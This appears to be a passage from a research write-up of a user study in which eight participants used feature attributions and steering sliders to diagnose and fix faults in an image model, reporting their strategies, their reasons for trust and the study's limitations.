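With attribution alone, all eight participants looked for connections between features and predictions. One guessed that the model had read the text in the picture. With the sliders, all eight completed at least one test of cause and effect, and six stated a hypothesis before making the change. Seven mainly suppressed suspicious features, and only two strengthened features that supported the right answer. The tool ranked features by their contribution to the wrong prediction, which may have encouraged suppression.

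The participants' reasons for trusting the explanations changed too. Before steering, the two who expressed strong trust based it on how plausible the explanations looked. After steering, six participants based their trust on how the model had responded. The steering phase always came second, so practice could explain some of this change.

All eight participants corrected both faults, but three of the 16 corrections succeeded without a correct diagnosis. In one, the participant fixed the text fault after four attempts without noticing what was wrong or identifying the feature responsible. In the other two, a participant recognised the fault but did not find the responsible feature. The tasks had clues that anyone could see in the picture, and Labarta and colleagues warn that such a high success rate may not carry over to subtler faults.

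One participant called a successful correction "a proof for the hypothesis", but the test can't prove it, because removing an unrelated feature might also have changed the prediction. The procedure did not ask participants to try this. Adding decoy features with false descriptions would show whether people trust a wrong explanation just as much when its slider corrects the prediction.

Without prompting, five participants qualified their claims about cause, and one asked whether the features were independent of each other. When the interviewers asked about risks, three worried that changing one feature would disturb others, and three said that fixing one image does not show that the fix will generalise. One wanted results on a full test set. Another suggested that the tool display a global score beside each correction, so that users could decide whether a local fix was worth its effect on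 the rest of the model.
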